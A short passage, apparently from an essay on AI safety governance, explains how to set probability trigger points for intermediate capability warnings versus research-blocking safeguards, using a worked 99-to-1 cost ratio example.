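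A model just below an intermediate warning level is as hard to classify as one just below the main threshold, but an error there does much less harm. Suppose a warning commits a developer only to a month of further testing and to telling a regulator. If a missed warning is 99 times as bad as a needless one, the trigger point is a 1% chance that the model has reached the level, so weak evidence is enough to issue the warning. Safeguards that block legitimate research do more harm when they aren't needed, so they need a higher trigger point, and more of the decision can be left to judgement.
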